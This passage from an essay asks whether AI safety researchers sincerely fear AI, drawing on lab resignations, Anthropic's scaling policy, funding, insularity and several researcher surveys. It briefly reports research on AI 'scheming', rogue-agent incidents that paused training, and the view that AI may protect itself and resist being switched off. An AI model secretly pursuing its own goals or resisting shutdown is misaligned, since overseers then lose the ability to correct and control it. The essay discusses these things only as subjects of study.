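Employees have said much the same about themselves. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 in protest at the race, Hubinger stayed but publicly agreed with him about the danger, adding that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Marks said companies kept building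 because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Thompson's observation supports two accusations, that these people can't really believe what they say, or that they believe it and are behaving badly. Only the first is about sincerity, and people do sometimes take part in things they think are dangerous. But the second matters too, because if the reasons for staying are very weak, it is more likely that people accept them for money or comfort.

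Most jobs at AI labs are harder to defend than safety research. In the 2023 version of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, since rewritten, 80,000 Hours said that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, including those in sales and human resources, probably speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. It advised readers to avoid such jobs unless they had great trust in the company's leaders, but it thought some safety and security jobs there were among the most useful anywhere.

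### "Someone will build it anyway"

Carlsmith accepts most of the objection. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, that medical and economic benefits don't justify the present risk, and that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction. He thinks trying to build superintelligence now could be justified only by the kind of argument that says somebody else will build it otherwise, in which case the world may be safer with a careful company among the leaders.

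A leading company can test its own models for danger, warn others, and set standards that competitors copy. 80,000 Hours says that Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying safeguards to its models' abilities seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. Carlsmith felt worse about a world without Anthropic than about the present one, but he noted that a fair comparison would have to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

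This reply assumes that competitors would reach the same point at about the same time anyway, that the careful company will stay careful when that becomes expensive, and that its presence doesn't speed up the others. Any of these assumptions could be false. 80,000 Hours warns that a developer may race because it thinks a rival's plans are riskier. If every company thinks that about its rivals, they all race, and each can sincerely say it is doing so for safety.

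There is already some reason to doubt that Anthropic will stay careful. It abandoned one of its unilateral safety commitments in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, has said when he would stop helping to build an AI. In an interview that a reader quoted under Carlsmith's essay, he said he would want to stop if the AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would lead to regulation or only to mockery. That position is reasonable, but it gives outsiders no clear threshold to hold the company to. Someone who wanted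 to keep building could conclude for years that a pause would not lead to regulation.

Individual employees sometimes use a weaker version of the argument, that somebody else would take the job if they turned it down. 80,000 Hours mostly rejects this. A company offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, its first choice will probably do more harm than its second. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest the companies are short of skilled people.

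### The need for access

Safety researchers also reply that they can do better work inside a lab, because it has stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. This argument doesn't depend on the lab being good for the world. Carlsmith believes that some people do good work in organisations that do harm overall, and he thinks Hubinger's work at Anthropic would be worth doing even if Anthropic were such an organisation.

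Working inside an AI company may not give researchers much useful information. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris guesses that the information is about as useful as a crystal ball that shows the next two and a half months. He runs Redwood Research, which competes with the labs for staff, so he has some reason to favor a low estimate. He still wants safety researchers inside the labs. In *Ten people on the inside*, he argues that even ten thoughtful employees with a small budget could substantially reduce the risk from a reckless company, especially if outsiders did research for them to use. Employees would still have to install any safeguards that outsiders invented.

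This reply fails if the company doesn't give its safety staff what they need. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to one of its safety teams. Several senior members left in spring 2024, reportedly in part because the team had not received it, and OpenAI then closed the team. The reply also fails if safety research adds more danger by speeding up the race than it removes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, and 80,000 Hours says it arguably sped up the whole field.

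### Refusing the job

People who refuse lab jobs on principle think that almost any work for these companies helps them build AI systems that should not exist yet. They believe a newcomer has no real power to slow a lab down, and that the company will use whatever it can from the newcomer's safety research to improve its products. They would rather work at a nonprofit, in government or on a campaign to stop the race. Coxon left the industry altogether. Cankaya's work on verification also serves the aim of stopping the race, since countries are unlikely to accept a treaty they can't check.

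The case for refusal depends on outsiders being able to do nearly as much good, or on governments being able to stop the race. If neither is true, the main result is that the most worried people leave the technology to be built by the least worried. Carlsmith supports a coordinated halt, but he points out that most versions of one would only delay AI development, and someone would have to use that time to learn how to make AI safe.

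### One estimate, several careers

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe. She puts the chance at 6% if a careful company builds superintelligence first and 12% if a careless one does, and she gives the careful company a one in three chance of being first. If she builds models at the careful company and raises its chance of being first by one in 10,000, she lowers the overall risk by 6 in a million, which is one ten-thousandth of the six-point difference. If she instead campaigns for an international pause that would halve the risk, and makes it more likely by one in 5,000, she lowers the risk by 10 in a million. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the comparison depends on the assumptions.

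| Career | What she assumes | Change in risk, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Building models at the careful company | Rivals go no faster because of her | −6 |
| Building models at the careful company | Rivals hurry, which adds 10 | +4 |
| Safety research at the company | It prevents 10 but speeds up the race, which adds 3 | −7 |
| Safety research at the company | It prevents 10 but speeds up the race, which adds 5 | −5 |
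| Safety research at a nonprofit | Weaker access, so it prevents only 6 | −6 |
| Campaigning for a pause | She makes a pause likelier by 1 in 5,000 | −10 |
| Campaigning for a pause | She makes a pause likelier by 1 in 50,000 | −1 |

If she doubts that campaigning works, her choice between safety research at the company and at the nonprofit depends on whether her work at the company adds 3 or 5 in a million to the risk by speeding up the race, a difference nobody could measure. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe hardly matters to the choice, because the careers would rank in the same order if she halved every figure in the table. Hubinger and Coxon can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to work at Anthropic.

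Some people's decisions would not depend on these calculations. A person who thinks it wrong to help impose a 10% risk of death on people who never agreed to it would refuse to build the models. Another might accept that risk for the sake of curing diseases and gladly build them.

Working at a lab is therefore weak evidence that someone's fear is insincere. But a researcher who is offered a large salary has to judge whether taking the job is justified. No evidence can settle that question, and she can take the money with a clear conscience only if she answers yes, so she could sincerely believe in the danger and still be wrong about why she took the job.

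### What conviction should look like

If conviction drives these careers, we would expect some people to have entered the field before it paid well, and some to still choose nonprofits when they could work at a lab. Not all would, because a sincere researcher who thinks safety work requires the access a lab provides has a good reason to take a lab's salary. We would also expect researchers to look for another way to work on the same problem when a grant ends or an employer disappoints them, and to leave the field if they become convinced that the danger is small.

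Researchers who act on what they believe should also be willing to lose something by disagreeing with their employer. Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). 80,000 Hours advises people who join a lab to keep savings and friends outside it so that they can quit. Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the company kept him from writing in public as he wanted to. An employee who keeps quiet may still be acting on her beliefs, if she thinks she can do the most good from inside and wants to protect her influence.

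## The case that belief is sincere but shaped by community and employer

A researcher can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still owe that belief partly to her friends, her reading, and the people who pay her. Observers who hold this view think that if she had joined a different student society or taken a different job, she might hold a different opinion just as sincerely.

### A community that produces its own knowledge

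Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues set out an academic version of this view in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They use "epistemic culture" to mean the shared values and habits by which a group decides what it knows. They started with the FTX Future Fund, the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. They looked at who received its AI safety grants, then at the websites, forums and papers that connected the recipients.

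They describe four channels through which the culture spreads. Most people first encounter it through career advice and web forums. 80,000 Hours teaches readers to rank problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, then lists jobs to match. Ahmed said in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that newcomers tend to read the same few books, such as *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive make the work feel urgent. Research papers often go straight onto the forums without peer review, and other people build on them within days. Prize competitions pay outsiders to work on questions the community has chosen, and its judges pick the winners.

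Forecasting and recruitment reinforce each other. A forecast that AI will soon match people gives career advisers a reason to recruit, and recruits write papers that forecasters read. Urgency also gives researchers a reason to skip outside checks. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone expecting human-level AI within two years might feel there was no time to spend on writing.

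Ahmed and colleagues show how beliefs could spread, but they did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after joining. Ahmed has since interviewed people who work on alignment. She called most of her interviewees "very earnest" and said that not all of them were effective altruists. But she uses a severe label for the field, "epistemic monoculture", in the title of a talk on this work, announced in the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025).

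The First Monday paper, which studies insularity, itself had friendly reviewers. It appeared in a special issue for work about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher. The issue's editors told Justin Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the contributors had reviewed one another. They said earlier reviewers had pressed authors to be less critical of the field. That may be so, but few sceptical outsiders checked the paper.

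### How separate the community is

People who form their opinions within a group probably also write papers with others in it. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The papers dealt with either AI safety or AI ethics, which covers present harms such as bias and unfairness. They labelled authors as safety or ethics researchers by the keywords in their papers and linked any two who had written together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of links joined people with the same label. A chain of five or fewer links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

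The gap between the two fields is modest and appears on both sides. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own field, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. Both figures are lower than the overall one, presumably because people who publish on both subjects are counted differently. Roytburg and Miller emphasize that 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields run through the best-connected 5% of authors. With shuffled labels the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of that concentration comes from the structure of the network. 51% of these authors had work that touched both fields.

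Most of these authors' motives are also not in dispute. Roytburg and Miller count 9,634 pure safety authors, nearly nine times McAleese's total for the whole field, and they exclude the forum posts and company reports where much of the alignment community publishes.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who work, live and sometimes sleep with one another in a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy.) When David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't submit work to conferences, one common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, came from OpenAI, went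 on to a senior safety post in the US government, and is married to an adviser at Coefficient. None of this is improper, but it means that a mistaken idea could pass through a company, a nonprofit, a funder and a government without anyone finding it strange.

### Who joins

Selection can produce agreement within a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 1,000 students hear the argument that AI might kill everyone, and 50 find it convincing. Forty of those 50 go into AI safety, and five of the other 950 join because the work is interesting. Then 89% of the new recruits would believe the argument, although 95% of the students who heard it did not. These numbers are invented, but any field that people enter because of an argument will show this effect to some degree.

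Later steps narrow the group further. Recruiters look for people who resemble themselves. *Now What*, a LessWrong post about building the field, describes the common reasoning that bringing in two people like yourself doubles your impact, and calls it a pyramid scheme argument. Employers in a hurry prefer applicants they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger but can simply message a friend.

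The unconvinced students in the example may be wrong, and many of them may have thought about the argument for only ten minutes. But agreement among the people who stayed is poor evidence either way, because nearly everyone who disagreed had left.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that they and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and asked other donors to correct Coefficient Giving's "blind spots". As an example, they said they had been slow to see that better AI models made technical safety research more valuable, and were now catching up.

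One rough comparison with climate philanthropy implies that donors gave AI safety a total of $450 million to $750 million in 2024. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient, says the organisation expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year. A new grantmaker would probably handle more than $30 million in their first year. Besides choosing among other people's ideas, staff increasingly decide what the field lacks, find a founder and help start a new organisation.

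A funder can shape researchers' opinions without asking anyone to profess a view. A grantmaker who thinks a topic is promising pays for a team. The team takes on fellows, who learn the topic from people who believe in it, and some of them later become mentors or grantmakers. Researchers who preferred another topic find less money and gradually leave. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this has happened with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. He calls the enthusiasm for it misguided and blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them.

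Funding may change what researchers work on more easily than what they believe. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used FTX money to buy themselves out of teaching and thought of it as a grant like any other. AI safety also has donors other than Coefficient, including Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an Effective Altruism Forum post. The post compares Coefficient to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, but mainly for causes such as farm animal welfare. Coefficient says that many of its best grantees want to get only a minority of their money from any one source.

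The next large donors may be Anthropic's employees, many of whom have pledged to give money away. METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. According to Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, several other nonprofits have published no policy on gifts from lab staff.

### Who employs

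Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion because it suits you while believing that you have judged fairly. For example, a researcher might join a lab for good reasons and receive shares that vest over several years. Then a question comes up on which the evidence is thin, such as whether the company should pause. She thinks about it carefully, and can truthfully say so, but she looks harder for flaws in the case for pausing than in the case against it. Her colleagues have the same interests, so the arguments they hear and improve together mostly favor continuing, and those who remain unconvinced eventually leave.

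Carlsmith acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives" in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to quit and could cope if his shares lost value. A reader who objected to his taking shares thought this precaution was too weak, because Carlsmith could lose a great deal of money if he concluded that further training was unsafe.

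Employers can also influence what researchers publish without changing what they think. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be approved. Outsiders who read only the published work would think the researchers were more optimistic than they really are.

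### Karnofsky and the price of caution

In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The main justification for dropping it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was the familiar argument about less careful rivals. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy and defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

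Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction available "per unit of business pain". He hopes companies will adopt more and more safety measures that don't slow them down, because governments find it easier to require what companies already do. He thinks rigid promises backfire, because staff have a reason not to admit that a model is dangerous if admitting it triggers a halt. Anthropic's old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers within about two years, which he thought impossible without pausing, perhaps for years. He thinks rivals would treat such a pause as an opportunity and politicians would see the company as deluded.

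Transformer reported that critics call this motivated reasoning. A reader of Karnofsky's post was astonished that people could write so much about it without mentioning that he stood to become a billionaire by marriage once Anthropic went public. Karnofsky had raised the problem himself in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), where he wrote that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away".

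Karnofsky's conflict of interest gives him a motive for the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the motive produced it. It might help to know if his opinion changed when his interests did. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's sharpest critics, said that Karnofsky had been consistent in their conversations about the policy. Another reader disagreed, quoting an earlier report in which Karnofsky described commitments to delay AI development "if needed". Karnofsky answered that he had always aimed for regulation, and that the same report allowed for escape clauses. But even perfect consistency would prove little, because he was already married to Anthropic's president when he helped devise such policies in 2023.

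Some people without Karnofsky's stake in Anthropic agree with part of his conclusion. Habryka thinks the company should stop scaling up its models and campaign for a pause, yet he called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, given its aims. Views of the policy also depend on how much risk falls as precautions improve, and two people could disagree about that even if neither owned shares. Karnofsky thinks each modest measure helps a little, and in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours he put the chance of a good outcome at about 50%, even if humanity stays reckless. Someone who expects near-certain disaster without drastic measures would see little point in modest ones.

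The case against some of Karnofsky's colleagues is stronger. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the Responsible Scaling Policy bound the company to its commitments. Evan Hubinger once rebuked a critic for doubting this, saying the conditions for a pause were very clear. After the policy changed, Hubinger said people should now expect less from such policies, because they depended on becoming law, which had become extremely unlikely. His opinion moved in the same direction as his employer's, but the prospects for regulation had worsened since 2023, so an unbiased person might have changed their mind too. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke important promises, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that none of this meant Karnofsky or the company didn't care about safety.

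### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Every research field attracts people who think its subject matters, and they then learn the views of its senior researchers. Few people who think climate change is a hoax become climatologists, for example. Academics also marry one another so often that the difficulty of finding two jobs at one university has a name, the two-body problem. Selection and friendship aren't enough to discredit AI safety, since they would also discredit most of science. But climatologists can check their forecasts against measured temperatures, and strangers review their papers. AI safety researchers can't check forecasts of catastrophe in the same way, because the one they fear could happen only once. They therefore need outside criticism more than most scientists do, though many of them get less of it.

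AI safety researchers do criticise one another. When Anthropic changed its policy, Yudkowsky said he had never had any faith in the old one, while Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, defended the new commitments. But nearly all the disagreement was about what to do, and hardly anyone questioned whether advanced AI was dangerous.

The origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, either. Suppose a woman believes that smoking causes cancer because her parents, both doctors, told her so as a child. She never looked at the evidence, and she is right. Her upbringing affects only how much weight other people should give her opinion. If she would have believed it whatever the facts were, a stranger learns nothing about smoking from her and should read the studies. Similarly, the number of worried AI safety researchers is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, but their arguments and experiments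 are as good or bad as if someone else had produced them.

Experiments still need interpreting, and worried researchers may misinterpret them. A paper quoted by Transformer compares research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, with attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. The paper accepts that most safety researchers are genuinely concerned, and argues that this concern is why they may over-interpret. The objection has less force against events such as the rogue-agent incidents that led Anthropic to pause some training in summer 2026, because people could see that something had gone wrong without reading hidden intentions into a transcript.

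Community and employer also shape the beliefs of people who think the danger is small. An engineer who makes models more powerful for a living and owns shares in her company has a financial reason to think so, and she would worry more if she agreed with Hubinger that the danger is large.

### What this view predicts about careers

If community shapes belief, people who enter AI safety should stay committed to the cause, because their friends, reading and sense of purpose all support it. Their opinions on strategy should be less stable. A researcher who moves from a nonprofit to a lab would still think AI about as dangerous as before, but would gradually come to think better of the lab and worse of pausing AI development. Someone who left a lab would gradually shift the other way. Nonprofit researchers would come to see more merit in whatever their main funder had begun to support.

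Showing that employers shape beliefs about a pause would require following the same people over several years. A one-time survey that found lab staff more hostile to a pause than nonprofit staff would not be enough, because people who dislike pauses are more likely to join labs. New information could also change lab staff's minds, but if Shlegeris is right that working inside a lab gives people only about two and a half months' foresight, such information could hardly explain a large shift.

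Carlsmith may be a counterexample, since he joined Anthropic while still supporting restraint on AI development. But he wrote that as he was arriving, and it would be stronger evidence if he still held the view after his shares had vested. Anthropic's changes of direction offer another test. In February 2026 the company gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally, and on 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model. Employees who follow the company would have found good reasons for both decisions, while those who follow their own judgment should have been divided over at least one.

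## How sincerity can be tested, and what researchers say

A researcher's motives are private, so others have to infer them from what she says and does. Some of this is much better evidence than the rest, because she would be unlikely to say or do it if she weren't sincere.

Take a lab researcher who resigns in protest at the risks her company is running. Suppose that 10% of sincere people in her position would do this, but only 1% of people who pretend to be worried. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this part of the argument.) Dividing 10% by 1% gives a likelihood ratio of 10, which means that a sincere person is ten times as likely to resign as a pretender. To work out how far the resignation should change your opinion of her, multiply your earlier odds by that ratio:

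odds after = odds before × (chance of the act if sincere ÷ chance of the act if pretending)

If you started with even odds that she was sincere, they are now 10 to 1 in her favour, or a 91% chance. If you started with odds of 4 to 1 against her, they are now 10 to 4 in her favour, or 71%.

An admirable act is no evidence of sincerity if pretenders would do it as often as sincere people. Staying in the job is also weak evidence. If 90% of sincere people and 99% of pretenders would stay, a 50% chance that someone is sincere falls only to 48% when they stay.

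Someone who thinks the researcher resigned for publicity is disputing the estimate that 1% of pretenders would resign. If 5% of pretenders would resign to become famous, the ratio falls to 2 and the chance that she is sincere falls to 67%. Debating this estimate is more useful than debating her character, because people can look into how much fame such resignations usually bring.

The calculation compares belief with pretence and leaves out where the belief came from. A researcher who picked up her fears from friends and colleagues is as sincere as one who developed them alone, and would probably resign about as often. So a resignation is evidence against the view that alarm is self-serving, but it doesn't show whether a community shaped the belief.

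### Why famous cases mislead

Suppose 1,000 people work at the labs, with the same 10% and 1% chances of resigning in protest. The number of protest resignations depends on how many of them are sincere.

| Sincere employees | Sincere people who resign | Pretenders who resign | Total resignations | Share of resigners who are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 53% |
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 91% |
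| 900 | 90 | 1 | 91 | 99% |

A journalist looking for an employee who quit on principle will find one in every row, because about ten would resign even if all 1,000 were pretenders. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the workforce from one such person, but we can learn a lot from the total, since 91 resignations would be very unlikely if everyone were pretending. Critics make the same mistake when they point to a safety researcher who left for a better-paid job building models, since any large group will include a few of those too.

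Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is good evidence about him, but we can't draw conclusions about his colleagues from it without knowing how many others left and why. Press coverage is a poor guide because people who leave quietly, for example to join a hedge fund, don't publish statements about it. Surveys that try to trace every graduate of a fellowship avoid much of this problem.

People are also tempted to count the same evidence several times in famous cases. A researcher who resigns, explains why in an essay and repeats the explanation on a podcast has made one decision. Multiplying the odds that she is sincere by 10 for each of the three would turn even odds into 1,000 to 1, but someone who resigned for publicity would also have written the essay and gone on the podcast.

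### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an act that is easier for someone who holds a belief than for someone who pretends to. A researcher who turns down a lab salary to work at a nonprofit gives up the same money whatever she believes. But if she thinks AI might kill everyone, in return she gets to work on what matters most to her. A pretender doesn't get this benefit, so fewer pretenders make this choice.

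Someone might choose a nonprofit over a large company because they dislike large companies or think they will make their name faster at the nonprofit. The more people choose it for such reasons, the weaker the choice is as evidence of sincerity. A resignation is also weaker evidence if the person has another well-paid offer, and stronger if they leave valuable shares behind.

Speech can also be evidence of sincerity when it carries a risk, as when an employee criticises her company under her own name and could lose her job. Surveys are weak evidence of motive, mainly because people risk nothing by filling in an anonymous questionnaire. A sincere safety researcher will almost always say that advanced AI is dangerous, but so will one who is there for the salary, because the job makes little sense otherwise. If 95% of sincere researchers and 85% of pretenders would say so, the likelihood ratio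 is only about 1.1.

Anonymity removes the reason to impress other people, but a researcher who has talked herself into a convenient belief will still report it honestly. Survey answers are more informative when they are inconvenient for the person giving them or differ from what she thinks her colleagues believe.

Even a perfect test of sincerity would not show how committed someone is or whether they are right. Two neighbours may both sincerely believe that their town will flood, yet only one sells her house at a loss and leaves. She is more committed, but her sacrifice is not evidence that the flood will come. Similarly, a resignation can show that a researcher means what she says about the dangers of AI without being evidence that she is right.

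### What people say they would do

Surveys are especially poor at measuring commitment, because respondents can say what they would give up without giving it up. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of these, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out to the media or online.

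The 31% figure combines resigning with threatening to resign, which are very different. The closest real case was Project Maven, a Pentagon computer vision project that Google had joined. In 2018 a petition signed by some 3,000 Google employees persuaded the company not to renew the contract, but signing alongside thousands of colleagues was much safer than resigning. The share who would actually have resigned is probably far below 31%.

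The survey is better evidence that concern about AI safety is common among researchers who have little to gain from it. It was done before ChatGPT, and only 15% of respondents said they were very familiar with AI safety, which the questionnaire defined as having worked on it. Yet 68% thought it should have a higher priority. In a similar survey in 2016 the figure was 47%, though some of the rise may come from a change in the definition of safety.

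That definition was broad enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, which a researcher could support without fearing a catastrophe. Respondents also rated value alignment (keeping AI systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values) as less important than the American public did. So machine-learning researchers wanted more safety work before it paid well, but they weren't unusually alarmed. Zhang and colleagues contacted 3,030 people, and only 17% answered, even with a one in ten chance of a $250 gift card.

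### The 2024 survey of alignment researchers

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 people in the field, almost all recruited through a form posted on LessWrong. The three work at AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research and that promised to give $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent. The survey covers an earlier, smaller field, before most of the current fellows had joined.

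Most respondents were under 30. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one, which is close to the ratio in the wider profession, since 91% of the machine-learning researchers in the 2019 survey were men. About 55% called themselves politically progressive to some degree, and four people called themselves conservative. Respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, among others, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

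The donation may have affected who answered. The published donations total $3,720, or 93 payments of $40, and 37 of those payments went to AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme that was then short of money. One respondent said he had filled in the form largely to help the camp and wasn't sure he counted as an alignment researcher. The company replied that only seven respondents had listed the camp as their affiliation, and that the camp's public appeal for money could explain why so many people chose it.

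Another critic expected the form to attract junior people with time to spare. The company replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. That makes the sample respectable but not necessarily representative, because people who seldom read LessWrong were unlikely to see the form and are the most likely to hold different views.

The survey measured temperament and opinion but did not ask why people had joined the field. Alignment researchers were more neurotic (prone to worry and other negative emotions), more open to new ideas, more conscientious and more extraverted than the general population. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may draw people to the field. If so, this is slight evidence of sincerity, because people who were only pretending to worry would have no particular reason to be anxious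 by nature. The researchers could still be sincere if, as a sceptic might argue, their anxiety led them to overestimate danger. Age may also explain part of the difference in neuroticism, since young adults tend to score higher and the comparison group came from another study.

Respondents also scored high on compassion as a moral value and low on tradition. More than 70% were extremely patient about money, based on questions that asked them to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Berg and colleagues treat this patience as further evidence that the researchers are sincere. It is weak evidence, because someone planning a lucrative career also needs patience, and a person can be willing to wait for their own money without caring about future generations.

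### Did they repeat what their colleagues thought?

In the most useful part of the survey, respondents gave their own opinions and then guessed the community's. If researchers mainly adopt the views of those around them, the two answers should match, but on several questions they didn't. Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, within five years, but they guessed that their colleagues did. They overestimated how much others valued high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5. They were also more hopeful about making real progress on alignment than they thought their colleagues were.

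People who misjudge their community's opinion are not simply repeating what they take to be the approved answer, which is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim that community shapes belief. The community can still influence them, for instance through a few well-known writers.

Respondents accurately guessed which research topics others found promising. They favoured interpretability and evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave), and they knew that others did too. This fits Dan Hendrycks's complaint that funders and prominent labs have made some topics popular. It could also reflect how visible the popular topics are, since anyone can see which teams are hiring. In written comments, some respondents called the field insular and too dependent on a few leading thinkers.

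More than 60% of survey respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. A reader who filtered the data found that support was about 55% among those who had published a paper and about 75% among the rest. Established researchers may have had more to lose from a pause, or they may have thought about it for longer. A single survey isn't enough to tell which.

Respondents also generally rejected the idea that nobody should do alignment research if it might make AI more powerful. Berg and colleagues think this is because AI was already advancing so fast that safety research could hardly speed it up. That may be right, but people who work at an AI lab, or hope to, would also like to believe it. A sincere answer and a convenient one would be the same here, so we can't tell from the survey which respondents gave.

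### Why people signed the pause letter

Many people who raise the alarm about AI don't work on AI safety. In spring 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at MIT, contacted early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), they report that almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and that a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about.

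Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter although he said he "disagreed with almost every line". He signed because it was the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and reasons were both wrong, but expected it to get attention. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics, hoped it would make it easier for companies to justify being cautious.

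Most of them worried about misinformation, fraud, job losses or the power of a few large companies. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, compared AI firms unfavourably with civil engineers, who don't build a new kind of bridge and let the public try it out. James Koppel, a software engineer, was among the few who worried most about extinction, and thought even a 1% chance was enough reason not to build the technology.

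A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone fears extinction. This is a problem for campaigners who count signatures as votes for their own view. It is equally a problem for critics who think the letter's supporters used talk of extinction to draw attention away from present harms, since many signatories wanted to discuss those harms. The same caution applies to the lab employees' open letter of July 2026, whose signatories may have had very different reasons for signing.

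Signatories who agreed to talk to two students may have been more thoughtful than most, or keener to distance themselves from the letter. Critics had been attacking the letter for weeks by the time of the interviews, so some signatories may have remembered their reasons as more moderate than they had been. Struckman and Kupiec let interviewees approve how the paper presented them, which made the quotations more accurate but gave people a chance to make their motives look better.

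### Why experts disagree

If experts worried about AI catastrophe mainly because they were paid to work on safety, those without safety jobs should be largely indifferent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements.

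Safety researchers differed from other respondents mainly in how large they thought the danger was. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale (1 for strong disagreement, 5 for strong agreement), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most came from ERA, the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

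Field found that experts' answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others saw it as an agent that may come to protect itself and resist control. Those who saw AI as a tool tended to know less about AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on.

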